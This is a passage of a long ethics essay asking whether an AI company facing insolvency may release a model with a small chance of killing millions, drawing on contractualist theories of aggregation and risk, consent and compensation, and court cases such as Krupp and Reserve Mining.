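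The same article offers a test of when a claim is close enough to count. Imagine that someone who cares about themselves as much as morality allows must choose between their own claim and a stranger's life. If they may put their own claim first, it counts. Someone who can pay either to prevent their own paraplegia or to cure a stranger's fatal illness may choose themselves, since saving the stranger would be admirable but isn't a duty. Headaches don't count because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid one, so even the people with the headaches ought to agree that the stranger comes first.

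Critics object that under limited aggregation, adding an option nobody will choose can change which option is right. Suppose that losing a finger counts against paraplegia but not against death, that a billion lost fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia, and that those thousand cases outweigh one death. Someone who can prevent either the lost fingers or the paraplegia should save the fingers. If a third option is to save one person from death, the fingers no longer count, so they should prevent the paraplegia, even though the dying person isn't saved either way. The pattern is odd, but Voorhoeve replies that promises can produce it too. You may refuse an asylum seeker your spare room to protect your privacy. If you once promised the room to a friend who now wants it, you may no longer keep it empty, but you may still give it to the asylum seeker instead.

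### Careers, savings and pensions

During the Covid pandemic, Kamm asked in an essay for the *Boston Review* how to weigh the economic costs of a shutdown against the deaths that reopening would cause. According to course notes from Pomona College, Kamm criticises the idea that small harms to a very large number of people can outweigh a large harm to fewer people. The example in the notes is 40 million people harmed by unemployment.

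Unemployment is a minor setback for some people and a disaster for others, so it helps to apply Voorhoeve's test to each of the example firm's losses separately. A retired person with a pension of $30,000 might lose $300 a year. If only that person could save a dying stranger, and doing so would cost them $300 a year, they would have to pay. This holds even though many people keep $300 a year that a charity could use to save lives, because the test concerns what someone may do, not what people usually do, and assumes nobody else can step in. The pension claim therefore fails the test, and so do 50 million claims like it.

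An early employee whose entire savings are in the firm has a better claim. Most people would call it heroic to give up all their retirement savings to save a stranger, so this loss probably counts. A wealthy investor who loses $100 million and stays rich has a much weaker claim, because their life changes little. The largest dollar losses may therefore be among the first to exclude.

Job losses vary just as much. An engineer who starts another job next month has lost little more than the pensioner. A 55-year-old who never works again bears the loss for life, and reasonable people could disagree about whether morality requires such a sacrifice for a stranger. Kamm might be stricter, since according to Voorhoeve, she thinks even paraplegia is not always serious enough to count against death.

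Voorhoeve developed the test for rescues from natural harms, but the firm would cause the deaths itself. Nobody may kill a stranger to keep their own career, so applying the test unchanged is lenient towards the firm.

### What a small risk does to a complaint

The release will probably kill nobody, and contractualists disagree about how strong a complaint against a mere risk is. Ex ante contractualists judge it by each person's prospects beforehand, so someone exposed to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death has a complaint a thousandth as strong as someone facing certain death. Ex post contractualists judge it by the harm the victims end up suffering.

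Johann Frick's defence of ex ante contractualism, as Rüger sets it out, starts with a million children who will die of a virus unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves all of them but paralyses one of each child's legs. The other gives each child, independently, a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of death, which means about 1,000 children would die. Dying is worse than losing the use of a leg, so an ex post contractualist has to choose the first vaccine.

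Frick asks what someone who cared only about one of the children, Ann, would choose. If full health scores 10, death 0 and life with a paralysed leg 8, the first vaccine gives Ann 8 and the second an average of 9.99. The second is better for Ann and, for the same reason, for every other child. Whatever happens, the doctors can tell each family that the choice was in their own child's interest when they made it. Rüger rejects this argument but finds it "very seductive". Scanlon used to take the ex post side but has changed his position and credits Frick.

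Frick reasons the same way when people's interests conflict. A miner, also called Jones, will die underground unless he is rescued, but the money for the rescue could instead cut each of 100 future miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. That would save two lives on average. Frick would still rescue Jones, because no other miner has as strong a complaint.

The example firm's release is a conflict of this kind. The accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and would kill 10 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 1 in 820. If everyone is equally exposed, each person has about a 1 in 8 million chance of being killed. Someone with 40 years left to live would lose two and a half minutes on average. A worker who is certain to lose a job has a much stronger complaint, which outweighs each of the other 8.2 billion complaints when they are compared one at a time. The ex ante view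 therefore seems to permit the release, and perhaps even to require it, even if only one worker's job is at stake, because the view doesn't count how many people are on each side.

A far more dangerous model would hardly change this verdict. If the accident would kill everyone, each person's chance of death would be 1 in 10,000, an average loss of a day and a half of life expectancy. If the accident were certain and killed 10 million people at random, each person's chance would be 1 in 820, an average loss of 18 days. The Pennsylvania men who lost their jobs at 40 lost at least a year. On the ex ante view, one job loss as bad as theirs could therefore outweigh the certain deaths of 10 million people, provided nobody could know beforehand who would die.

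### Ted, Zeta and the future miners

In one of Francis's cases, a lottery will pick 800 of 8 million New Yorkers to die, and a rescuer can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian. Each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being picked, whereas Ted is certain to die without help, so on the ex ante view the rescuer should save Ted. By the same reasoning, the rescuer should save Ted's left hand rather than the lives of a trillion people whom a lottery will pick from a large enough population. Critics think results like these refute the ex ante view.

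Rüger attacks the ex ante view with a hostage case. A villain has put 26 people in glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass. He will shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, leaving the people in them slightly but permanently disfigured. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists spare Zeta. But suppose the boxes are opaque and a slightly disfigured life scores 9.5 out of 10. Each hostage's expected score is then 9.62 if the villain kills the one and 9.52 if he disfigures the rest, so the ex ante view now permits the killing. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make a difference.

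The firm benefits from similar ignorance. Each person's complaint is tiny only because nobody knows which 10 million people would die. If the world's population were larger, each complaint would be even smaller, though the number of deaths would be the same.

Steuwer defends a version of the ex ante view that removes some of this ignorance. On that version, the strength of a person's complaint depends on whether their fate is already settled, even if nobody can name them. Suppose the accident could kill only carriers of a particular gene, 1 in 820 people. Each carrier would then face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death instead of 1 in 8 million, whether or not they knew about the gene. Their complaints would be much stronger, but an expected loss of a day and a half of life still weighs less than the loss of a job.

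Frick accepts that the ex ante view sometimes goes too far. Suppose the money for rescuing Jones could protect 1,000 future miners instead of 100, saving 20 lives in expectation. Frick thinks that at some number like this, Jones should be left to die. Frick therefore lets people's overall well-being count alongside individual complaints. Counting overall well-being would presumably also rule out the example firm's release.

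Francis replies that Frick's added principle can't be simple addition, or enough headaches would again outweigh a death. Frick needs a principle that adds up deaths but not headaches, and such a principle would make the ex ante view unnecessary. Rüger objects that a theory loses much of its value if it can be supplemented with another principle whenever it gives the wrong answer. Both objections seem right about the firm's release, because only the added principle rules it out.

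### Driving and flying

An ex post contractualist can tell the firm that if the accident happens, 10 million people will have died for the sake of other people's jobs and savings. But over enough flights, air travel is practically certain to kill someone too, and that person has a stronger complaint than any passenger who would otherwise miss a holiday. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the dilemma this creates. Contractualists who look at actual outcomes can hardly justify the risks that most public policy creates, but if they look only at expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from a cost-benefit analysis. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles that forbid adding up harms work only in a handful of odd cases and would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct.

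We can consistently forbid the release and allow driving, even though each person's chance of dying because of the release is no greater than on many ordinary drives. The firm might cite that similarity as an objection, and it is a good one against someone who would ban every risk of death. It doesn't work against someone who also considers how many people will probably die and what forbidding the activity would sacrifice. Without roads, food and ambulances would not arrive, and a great many people would die or lose their livelihoods. Most people whom traffic endangers also depend on it. The release would cause 1,000 expected deaths to save 5,000 jobs and some money, so its benefits are much smaller relative to the deaths it would cause.

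Small conveniences are harder to defend in this way, and they pose a problem for limited aggregation. In *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, Dougherty (2013) points out that it seems wrong to cure many people's headaches rather than save someone's life, but acceptable to expose a person to a tiny risk of death to cure that person's own headache. Yet anyone who repeats this with enough patients will probably kill one of them, and the only benefit will be many cured headaches.

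*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) builds another chain of comparisons from this. It argues that one person dying is better than five million people each running a 1 in a million risk of death, because about five of them would die. Those five million people running that risk is, in turn, better than all of them having headaches for a day. So one person dying is better than five million people having headaches for a day.

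Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses risk to argue against every form of limited aggregation. On such views, we should save enough people from paralysis rather than one person from death, but should never let the person die to prevent migraines, however many. Horton argues that these views go wrong when someone makes a series of risky decisions. Each tiny risk of death seems worth taking to prevent a migraine, yet the whole series may exchange a life for a large number of migraines, which limited aggregation forbids. If Horton is right, we must either aggregate harms of every size or not aggregate at all.

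Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that exactly similar problems arise without any risk. Wu argues that limited aggregation conflicts with certain principles about how choices made at different times should fit together, and that those principles are mistaken. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, responds to an earlier argument of Horton's against limited aggregation. Horton's challenge is serious because officials and companies make series of risky decisions all the time. If a hundred firms each released a model like the example firm's, each could call its own risk tiny, but together they would create almost a 1% chance of an accident.

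The example firm could also apply the argument to its 50 million pension savers, each of whom would sensibly run a 1 in 8 million risk of death to keep $2,000. On average, about six of them would die. But the release puts the whole world at risk and causes 1,000 expected deaths, so the savers who would accept the risk make up less than 1% of the expected deaths.

### Ten million deaths at once

The accident would either kill 10 million people together or kill nobody. To find out whether this should matter, Steuwer compares three ways of endangering 40 million Californians. In the first, a roulette wheel picks exactly one of them at random to die. In the second, a separate gun points at each person and has a 1 in 40 million chance of firing, so there is a 63% chance that at least one person dies and a 26% chance that at least two do. In the third, a gas has a 1 in 40 million chance of turning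 toxic and killing everyone. In all three, each person faces the same risk and the expected number of deaths is one.

An ex post contractualist can discount the complaint of whoever turns out worst off by the chance that anybody dies. This complaint has its full strength with the wheel, because someone is certain to die, but is only a 40-millionth as strong with the gas. This view can therefore forbid the wheel while permitting the gas.

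The release resembles the gas. If it gave each of 8.2 billion people an independent 1 in 8 million risk of death, about 1,000 people would die, and at least one death would be practically certain. The worst-off person would then have a full complaint against death, and the firm would have to withhold the model. But the deaths would actually come all together or not at all, so the worst-off person's complaint is only against a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and it is weaker than a complaint against losing a job. This form of the ex post view therefore also permits the release, because the deaths would all come from a single catastrophe.

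Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, finds that on both the ex ante and the ex post view, people in the far future typically have only extremely weak claims to be protected from a catastrophe. Curran uses this as an argument against longtermism, the view that improving the far future should have a high moral priority. One can also reject the ex ante and ex post views instead. As Steuwer writes, a death is just as tragic for the person who dies however many others die too. Grouping the deaths together therefore can't make them easier to justify.

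Francis draws the opposite lesson from a case very close to the example firm's. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that 8 million New Yorkers will die, and 100 Texans face certain death. A rescuer can either remove the risk or save the Texans. Under the usual ex ante and ex post views, the rescuer should save the Texans, because each New Yorker's claim is too small to count. Francis would protect the New Yorkers, whose expected death toll is 800. On Francis's view, the low probability of a death reduces its weight but doesn't exclude it from being compared with a certain death.

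### What it would take to justify the release

Pairwise comparison permits the release if it discounts complaints by their probability in either of these ways. Without discounting, it forbids the release, but it would probably forbid flying too.

If limited aggregation treats risk as Francis proposes, the claims of all 8.2 billion people count and together weigh as much as 1,000 deaths. The pensions don't count, which leaves the careers and perhaps some ruined savers. Even if all 5,000 staff lost their careers for good, the firm would have to claim that five lost careers outweigh a death. In his example, Voorhoeve supposed that a thousand cases of paraplegia would outweigh a death. If losing a career were as bad as paraplegia, the whole workforce would outweigh five deaths at that rate, and the release would be permissible only if the chance of an accident were below 1 in 2 million. The firm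 could also count the workers who might suffer if its failure started a crash. Suppose a crash would end 10 million careers and the firm's failure made it two percentage points more likely. That would add 200,000 expected lost careers, enough to outweigh another 200 deaths, so the plea would still fail by a wide margin.

Full aggregation gives the firm its best chance among the views that let numbers count. It again counts the 50 million pension savers, so for each expected death, 50,000 people lose $2,000 each. Someone could reasonably think these losses are together worse than one death, especially if some of the savers are poor. The case is much weaker if the money belongs to a thousand investors who will still be rich afterwards, because full aggregation adds up harm to people's lives, and losing a dollar harms a millionaire less than a pensioner.

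Even with 50 million savers, the firm's case depends on the accident killing only 10 million people. If the accident would kill everyone, the release would cause 820,000 expected deaths, or one for about every 61 savers. The firm would then have to argue that 61 people losing $2,000 each is worse than one person dying.

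## Whether the danger may be moved onto people who never accepted it

Suppose the example firm's failure would do exactly as much harm as its release threatens to do. The firm still couldn't treat the two options as equally acceptable. A farmer whose field is about to flood may not save it by digging a channel that floods a neighbour's equally valuable field. The firm's failure would mostly hurt people who took a stake in it, whereas the release moves the danger onto strangers.

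### How much harm the act must prevent

A lesser-evil justification permits someone to harm innocent people to prevent a greater harm. In *Justifying Harm*, Rodin gives the example of a man who rushes to save an infant at the edge of a precipice and knocks over a bystander, bruising the bystander's ribs. The bystander did nothing to deserve this, but the harm is justified because the infant's life matters far more than bruised ribs.

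The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues in *Proportionality in War* that a person acting in self-defence may kill a culpable attacker to save just one life, even if the killing isn't the lesser evil, because the attacker's own conduct has made him liable to harm. The public has done nothing to make itself liable to harm by an AI company, so the company has to meet the stricter standard for harming the innocent.

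According to McMahan's *The Limits of Self-Defense*, if defending yourself would kill a bystander as a side effect, the harm to the bystander must be "substantially less than the harm the act would prevent". The bystander's death is presumably about as bad as yours, so under this standard you may not kill one bystander to save yourself. Section 34 of the German Criminal Code sets a similar standard.

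Philosophers tend to argue from cases and seldom propose an exact ratio of lives saved to lives taken. In the best-known case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a pedestrian can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most philosophers who think outcomes aren't all that matters still say the pedestrian may divert it. If they and McMahan are both right, an act that kills as a side effect must save more than one life for each life it takes, but need not save more than five. The standard is stricter for using someone as a means, since Morawetz's surgeon may not take one man's organs even to save eight patients. The firm would not be using its victims as a means, so it can claim the more lenient standard.

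The release fails the lesser-evil standard if we count only lives. It would cause an expected loss of 40,000 years of life, while closing the firm would cause its staff to lose at most 7,500. The standard might require the harm prevented to be five times the harm risked, but here it is less than a fifth. If money also counts, the firm's $100 billion loss is 7.7 times the value of the expected deaths, at $13 million each, which satisfies even a five-to-one ratio. Applying the standard therefore still requires deciding whether savings can outweigh lives.

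Helen Frowe takes the less common view that someone with a lesser-evil justification must nearly always act on it. The pedestrian would then have a duty to divert the trolley. By the same reasoning, if the release were justified, a board that closed the firm instead would usually be acting wrongly. Yet most people wouldn't condemn directors for losing their investors' money to avoid exposing strangers to a risk of mass death. Anyone who accepts Frowe's view and thinks those directors acted permissibly has to conclude that the release isn't justified. Most of Frowe's opponents think such justifications usually give permission without creating a duty, so the release could be justified even if closing the firm were also permissible.

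### When the harm is only a risk

The trolley will certainly kill someone, but the release probably won't. One way to extend the ratio to risks is to multiply the harm on each side by its probability, as the calculation above did. To see why this is reasonable, imagine again that 10,000 such firms released their models and one accident killed 10 million people. Even on the most pessimistic view of job loss, the firms would prevent the equivalent of 1.9 million early deaths among their staff. That would be a terrible trade, and each firm's release contributes a ten-thousandth of it.

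But people endanger one another all the time for much less than a life. Suppose driving to the cinema has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing a pedestrian. A standard that counted only lives would forbid the trip, because it saves nobody. If we count money, the trip is easily justified, because the risk is valued at 13 cents and the film at several dollars. Counting only lives seems too strict for small risks, but counting money would allow the firm to kill 50 people for certain. It is not obvious when we should use one method rather than the other.

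### The consequentialist reply

A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their outcomes, rejects any rule that requires saving more than one life for each life taken. People who die lose just as much whether a firm killed them or failed to save them. If we refuse to kill one person to save two because two aren't enough, one more person dies than had to.

This is a strong objection to the ratio, but accepting it would rarely change the conclusion about the firm. If we count only lives, the release also fails at one to one. If we count money, the release passes at both ratios in the original example, and fails at both if the firm's closure would cost society only $10 billion. The choice of ratio matters only if the closure would cost society between $13 billion and $65 billion. If the accident would kill everyone, the release fails at either ratio.

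Consequentialists also have a reason to care who bears the losses. A firm that keeps the profits from a risk while strangers die will take more risks than it would if it bore the losses itself. Consent matters to consequentialists too, because people who can refuse a risk usually accept it only if they expect to gain.

### What investors and staff agreed to

Heise online's *Investments are donations* reports that a notice on OpenAI's website told investors they could lose all their money and should consider their investment a donation. The notice also said it was hard to know what role money would play after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the work people do. An investor who accepted those terms can hardly complain if the company gives up profit for safety.

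OpenAI changed these terms in a reorganisation announced on 28 October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that every investor now holds the same kind of conventional stock in a public benefit corporation, and the page no longer includes the donation warning. But a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company. Fortune (2026) reported that the foundation has sole authority over safety and security decisions and a legal duty to put its mission ahead of the share price. Recent investors have therefore also bought shares in a company that may have to lose their money for the sake of safety.

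Anthropic's warnings are much longer. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Anthropic also warns that if it misses some payments, it could default on other agreements and lose its access to computing power. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the prospectus. If so, Anthropic warned investors more clearly that it might fail than that it might choose to risk failure to protect the public, though they still knew they could lose everything.

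Pension savers agreed to much less. Many have never heard of the companies their fund invests in, and somebody else chose the shares.

Employees also accept some risk when they join. They know that technology companies fail and lay people off, and many receive shares that could make them rich. But accepting that a job may end is different from agreeing to lose a career. A cook in the company canteen may have no shares, and an engineer's children did not agree to the risk. Consent therefore weakens the complaints of most people who would suffer from the firm's failure, though by very different amounts, and their losses still count.

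### The taxi driver and the public

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks the reader to imagine being in a taxi with two close relatives when a drawbridge begins to lift. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to say no, and compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then about to release the model GPT-5.

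Häggström thinks three differences between Altman and the driver all give Altman more reason for restraint. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger from a new model. The possible gain and loss are both far larger, since a useful model is worth much more than five minutes but everyone on Earth might die. The driver also asks the passengers first, whereas Altman asked few or none of the eight billion people he might be endangering.

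The comparison is less damaging to the example firm, which would lose much more than five minutes by holding back its release. The release also exposes each person to only a 1 in 8 million chance of death. A taxi driver may well expose passengers to more than that on an ordinary journey without asking, although the passengers chose to get in. If the accident would kill everyone, each person's risk rises to 1 in 10,000, and a driver would certainly have to ask passengers before exposing them to that risk to save a failing taxi business.

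Häggström cites the first nuclear test, in July 1945, as a precedent. Before the test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, but wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The project's leaders went ahead without asking the world's population. Unlike the directors of an AI company, they were at least working for an elected government at war.

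A company can't realistically ask eight billion people for their consent, and Häggström concedes that the medical rule of informed consent doesn't suit large engineering projects. If everyone had a veto, a single refusal would stop almost any new technology. But the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström quotes, says it is wrong to call an arrangement without a veto informed consent, because it leaves individuals "without the right to opt out". Häggström asks instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, which he did not see happening in August 2025.

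The firm might argue that the public consented through elected legislatures, which could have banned the release and didn't, but this argument is weaker for AI than for driving. It is fair for driving because legislatures have debated speed limits and licences for a century, and voters know that roads kill people. A legislature that hasn't banned an AI release may just not have dealt with the subject yet. California's SB 53 requires developers to plan for disasters, but it doesn't approve the risk of one. American voters also can't consent for the 96% of people who live in other countries. And if a firm could show that the law had approved its release, it wouldn't need to plead necessity.

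Häggström also cites polls suggesting that most people in the West want to slow the race towards superintelligence. Answers to such polls depend on the wording, and few respondents will have thought about any particular release. But the polls make it harder to argue that the public has tacitly accepted the risk.

Anthropic has given a trust some power to act for the wider public. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the five trustees have no financial interest in the company's success and directly elect three of its seven directors. They also nominate a fourth, but a committee that the founders are expected to control must consent to the appointment. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust can't make everyday decisions and might be unable to remove a majority of the board. Even if the trust had those powers, its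 approval of a release would not amount to public consent, because the public doesn't elect the trustees.

The public doesn't even receive the information that investors get. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), Chakravorti complains that the prospectus covers harms to other people only as possible costs to Anthropic. He and the charity Oxfam keep a register of 103 risks from AI, and he writes that people have borne the harms "mostly without consent or return". One example is a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a "Public Risk Statement" as well, which would tell people more about the danger but wouldn't let them refuse it.

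### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson has proposed a condition for imposing risks that doesn't require everyone's consent. In his view, each of us has a right not to be endangered by others, but others may still expose a person to a risk if doing so is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This explains why someone may drive to the cinema even though it endangers pedestrians. Those pedestrians probably drive or take buses too, and eat food that came by road.

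The release might well benefit most people. By American valuations, each person's share of the danger is worth about $1.63, and a model that helped discover one good drug could be worth more than that to almost everyone. However, the firm can count only the benefits that its rivals' models wouldn't provide anyway, and a farmer who never goes online might get none of those.

Fairness is harder to show because drivers impose roughly similar risks on each other, while the public imposes no comparable risk on the firm's shareholders, who would also keep most of the profits. A company can share some of its gains. Ortutay reports that Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund and that its founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Such pledges make the exchange fairer, but the company decides what to offer, and the public has no say in whether it is enough.

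Hansson's condition also applies to a whole practice, so we have to consider every release that the same plea would permit. If companies made 50 releases like the example firm's each year, a person's annual chance of dying in a resulting accident would be about 1 in 160,000. Many people would accept that risk in return for useful AI. If each accident would kill everyone, that chance would be about 1 in 200, and it is hard to imagine a benefit that would outweigh that risk.

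Some people would accept a large risk for themselves. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not halt AI development if its total chance of causing extinction were below 2%, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Aaronson calls this limit a person's "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying the limit to each AI release separately, since at 2% each, a few dozen releases would make extinction more likely than survival. Even if the limit covers all releases together, someone with a limit of 2% can't accept the danger on behalf of a neighbour whose limit is one in a million.

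### Paying for the dock

In November 1905, a violent storm made it unsafe for the steamship *Reynolds* to leave a dock in Duluth, Minnesota. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore out. The wind and waves threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage to the dock. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), Minnesota's highest court held that the crew had acted prudently but that the ship's owner had to pay for the damage, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense.

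So someone can be permitted to do something and still owe compensation for the damage. A dissenting judge thought the dock's owner had accepted the risk of storms by contracting with ships. Even that argument wouldn't help the example firm, because most of the people it endangers have no contract with it.

A shipowner who damages a dock in an emergency can pay for the repair and leave the dock's owner no worse off, which is part of what makes the damage acceptable. If the firm's model kills someone, a court can award money to the family, but nothing can compensate the person who died. The firm therefore needs a stronger justification than the shipowner does.

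The firm couldn't pay the families properly either. Even if it were worth $100 billion and somehow kept its full value after the accident, it could pay only $10,000 for each death, not $13 million. Nolan reported that insurance might not cover the rest. Anthropic's pledge of stock wouldn't fill the gap. 5% of the company would be worth about $88 billion at its value after the first day of trading, and the shares would probably lose most of that if the company caused the accident.

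The more convincingly a firm shows that it is close to insolvency, the less reason anyone has to believe that it could keep a promise to compensate its victims later.

The firm could instead pay people before the release. Giving everyone in the world $1.63 would cost about $13 billion, and investors who would otherwise lose $100 billion ought to be willing to provide it. If they refuse, they may not believe that the release would save their $100 billion. But sending people money isn't the same as getting their permission, because someone who would have refused the $1.63 faces the same danger after it arrives.

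A consequentialist might prefer to spend the money saving other lives. If a charity could save a life for $5,000, the firm could offset all 1,000 expected deaths for $5 million. Hardly anyone would let a driver run over a pedestrian in return for a donation that saves two people elsewhere, though offsetting a tiny risk seems less outrageous. But the firm's investors could give the charity $5 million whether or not the firm released its model, so the lives saved by the donation are not a reason to release the model.

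## How courts and regulators have weighed closing a business against danger

Judges and regulators have often had to decide whether a business may go on endangering people because stopping would ruin it. They did so without first settling how to add up harms, so their decisions are a useful check on the calculations for the example firm. But the cases raised different legal questions, since one was a criminal trial and others concerned pollution, an injured worker's claim or a regulator's powers. A judge may also refuse to close a factory without clearing its owner of wrongdoing.

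### Krupp's plant

On 31 July 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg gave judgment on Alfried Krupp, the owner of Germany's best-known arms company, and eleven of his officials. During the war the company had used prisoners of war, deported civilians and concentration camp inmates as forced labour. *United States v Krupp* (1948), the United Nations War Crimes Commission's report of the case, records that the number of French workers at the company's cast steel factory in Essen rose from 293 in October 1942 to 5,811 the following March. It also lists 5,787 Russians and 1,046 Poles at the factory by the end of 1942. At a penal camp run by the company itself, at least 15 inmates died of illness and malnutrition, and another 61 died when a bomb hit the trench that was their only air raid shelter.

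The defendants pleaded necessity, arguing that the armaments ministry had set production quotas, no other labour was available, and the government would have punished them severely for refusing. The tribunal took its rule from an American textbook, under which a defendant must have acted to avoid an evil "both serious and irreparable", had no other adequate means of escape, and chosen a remedy not "disproportioned to the evil". It also quoted the German criminal code of the time, which recognised only threats to "life and limb". Under the German rule, the loss of a factory, however valuable, would not have qualified.

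The plea failed mainly because the tribunal didn't believe the defendants had acted under pressure. Necessity requires a threat that makes people do what they otherwise wouldn't, and the tribunal found that the company had an "ardent desire to employ forced labour". In an earlier trial, another tribunal had partly accepted the same defence from the industrialist Friedrich Flick and his colleagues. It still convicted Flick and one colleague over a plant where the managers themselves had sought a bigger production quota and Russian prisoners to help meet it. An AI company could lose on the same ground if it had always meant to release its model, because it couldn't then claim that the threat of insolvency forced it to.

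The Nuernberg Military Tribunal also compared what the defendants risked by refusing to use slave labour with the danger to the labourers. It thought that, at worst, Krupp would probably have lost his plant and the other defendants their posts. Even if they had been sent to a concentration camp, it wrote, they would have been no worse off than the thousands of helpless people "whom they daily exposed to danger of death". It called the disparity in the number of victims "thought provoking".

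The tribunal therefore weighed the loss of a business and some jobs against a danger to many people's lives, and it counted "potential" victims as well as actual ones. An AI company faces a similar comparison. But Krupp's workers suffered more than danger. Whether or not a bomb ever fell, the company held them captive, starved them, let its guards beat them and used them as a means of filling its orders. The example firm's release would most likely harm nobody, and each person's chance of being killed would be 1 in 8 million, far below any plausible risk to a prisoner in wartime Essen. The judgment is strong authority that saving a plant cannot justify the certain and severe abuse of thousands of people, but much weaker authority about a small risk.

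The defendants made another argument that carries over more easily. They said Germany's war economy was in such difficulty that they could ignore the rules against plundering occupied countries. The ICRC's *United States v. Alfried Krupp et al* reprints the tribunal's answer that the laws of war were written for exactly such emergencies, and would be worthless if a country could ignore them whenever it thought its position was critical. Similarly, if legislators write a safety law because they expect competition to push AI companies into taking risks, competition is a poor excuse for breaking it.

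The tribunal convicted eleven of the twelve defendants of using forced labour. It imprisoned Krupp and confiscated his property, although the presiding judge dissented from the confiscation. In 1951 the American High Commissioner for Germany released him and gave the property back.

### Asbestos in Lake Superior

The Reserve Mining litigation of the 1970s is the closest precedent for the example firm because the danger was uncertain. Reserve, which belonged to the steelmakers Armco and Republic, processed taconite, a low-grade iron ore, at Silver Bay in Minnesota. Every day it washed about 67,000 tons of waste into Lake Superior. The federal government sued in 1972 to stop the pollution. It became a public health case in June 1973, when the plaintiffs argued that the waste contained fibres of asbestos or something very like it. Duluth and several other towns took their drinking water from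 the lake, and the people of Silver Bay breathed the plant's dust.

In *United States v. Reserve Mining Company* (1974), Judge Miles Lord of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to stop its discharges at one minute past midnight on 21 April 1974, which meant closing the plant. After a 139-day trial, Lord admitted that nobody could say how large the danger was, because asbestos diseases take 15 to 20 years to appear. He also accepted that unemployment can harm people's health. But he would not, under any circumstances, allow the people of Duluth to be "continuously and indefinitely exposed to a known ..." to preserve jobs in Silver Bay.

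Lord didn't think Reserve's owners had to choose between health and jobs anyway. The plant made about $60,000 a day in profit, and its owners earned 90 cents a year on every dollar they had invested. He found that they could spend $180 million to $200 million on cleaning it up without much effect on their finances. That was eight or nine years of the plant's profits, so Reserve might well have struggled to raise the money alone. But Lord treated Reserve as a mere instrument of its owners, two of the largest corporations in the country, and considered what they could afford. A court could do the same with an AI company whose largest shareholders are much richer than it is.

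The owners' conduct also counted against them. Reserve had told the court that its only alternative was a pipe to carry the waste to the bottom of the lake. But Armco had long since rejected the pipe as unworkable, and the companies had failed to hand over their plans for dumping the waste on land, despite a court order. When the chief executives finally proposed a site on land, they wanted to keep discharging into the lake for another five years. They also wanted money from the government and, in a condition Lord called "shocking", favourable findings from him about the danger to health.

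The Eighth Circuit suspended the order two days after Lord made it. In March 1975, in *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the court unanimously found that he had abused his discretion by closing the plant at once. Reserve had invested more than $350 million and had employed 3,367 people in 1970, with an annual payroll of about $31.7 million. Each mining job was thought to support four to six people, so 13,000 to 20,000 people may have depended on the plant.

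The evidence of danger was much less definite. Workers who breathed asbestos at work had died of cancer three to four times as often as expected. People in Silver Bay breathed far less of it, but nobody knew how much less, or what amount was safe. The fibre counts showed only that the town's air contained more fibres than the air in St Paul, far from the plant.

The danger from the water was even more doubtful, because nobody knew whether swallowing asbestos does any harm. One expert, assuming twice as many fibres in the water as Lord found on average, calculated that a Duluth resident swallowed about two-thirds as many fibres in 18 years as an asbestos worker did in four. Reserve's expert thought people would have to drink water with several hundred million fibres per litre for 60 years to match a worker's exposure. Their estimates of the exposure comparable to a worker's differed by a factor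 of more than 20. Researchers also examined tissue from dead residents who had drunk Duluth's water for at least 15 years, and found virtually no fibres from the plant.

The Eighth Circuit concluded that harm was not more likely than not, but it still ordered Reserve to end the pollution as a precaution. It drew on Judge Skelly Wright's recent dissent in a case about leaded petrol. Wright had argued that courts must consider the probability of a harm together with its severity, so even a fairly low probability can justify action if the consequences would be terrible. His own court adopted this view the following year. The Eighth Circuit would not close Reserve's plant immediately, because it weighed "unpredictable health effects" against the "clearly predictable" social and economic damage that closure would cause. Reserve's new offer to spend $243 million on the problem also influenced the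 decision.

The steelworkers' union argued that prolonged unemployment might harm people's health more certainly than the water or the air would, and the judges found this fairly persuasive. At the death rates in the later Pennsylvania study of job loss, about 6 to 12 more of Reserve's workers would have died in the first year after a closure. If the plant's waste gave a fatal cancer to 1 in 10,000 of Duluth's roughly 100,000 residents, about 10 people would die. Nobody at the trial could say whether the true risk was higher or lower, so the union's argument was reasonable but unproved.

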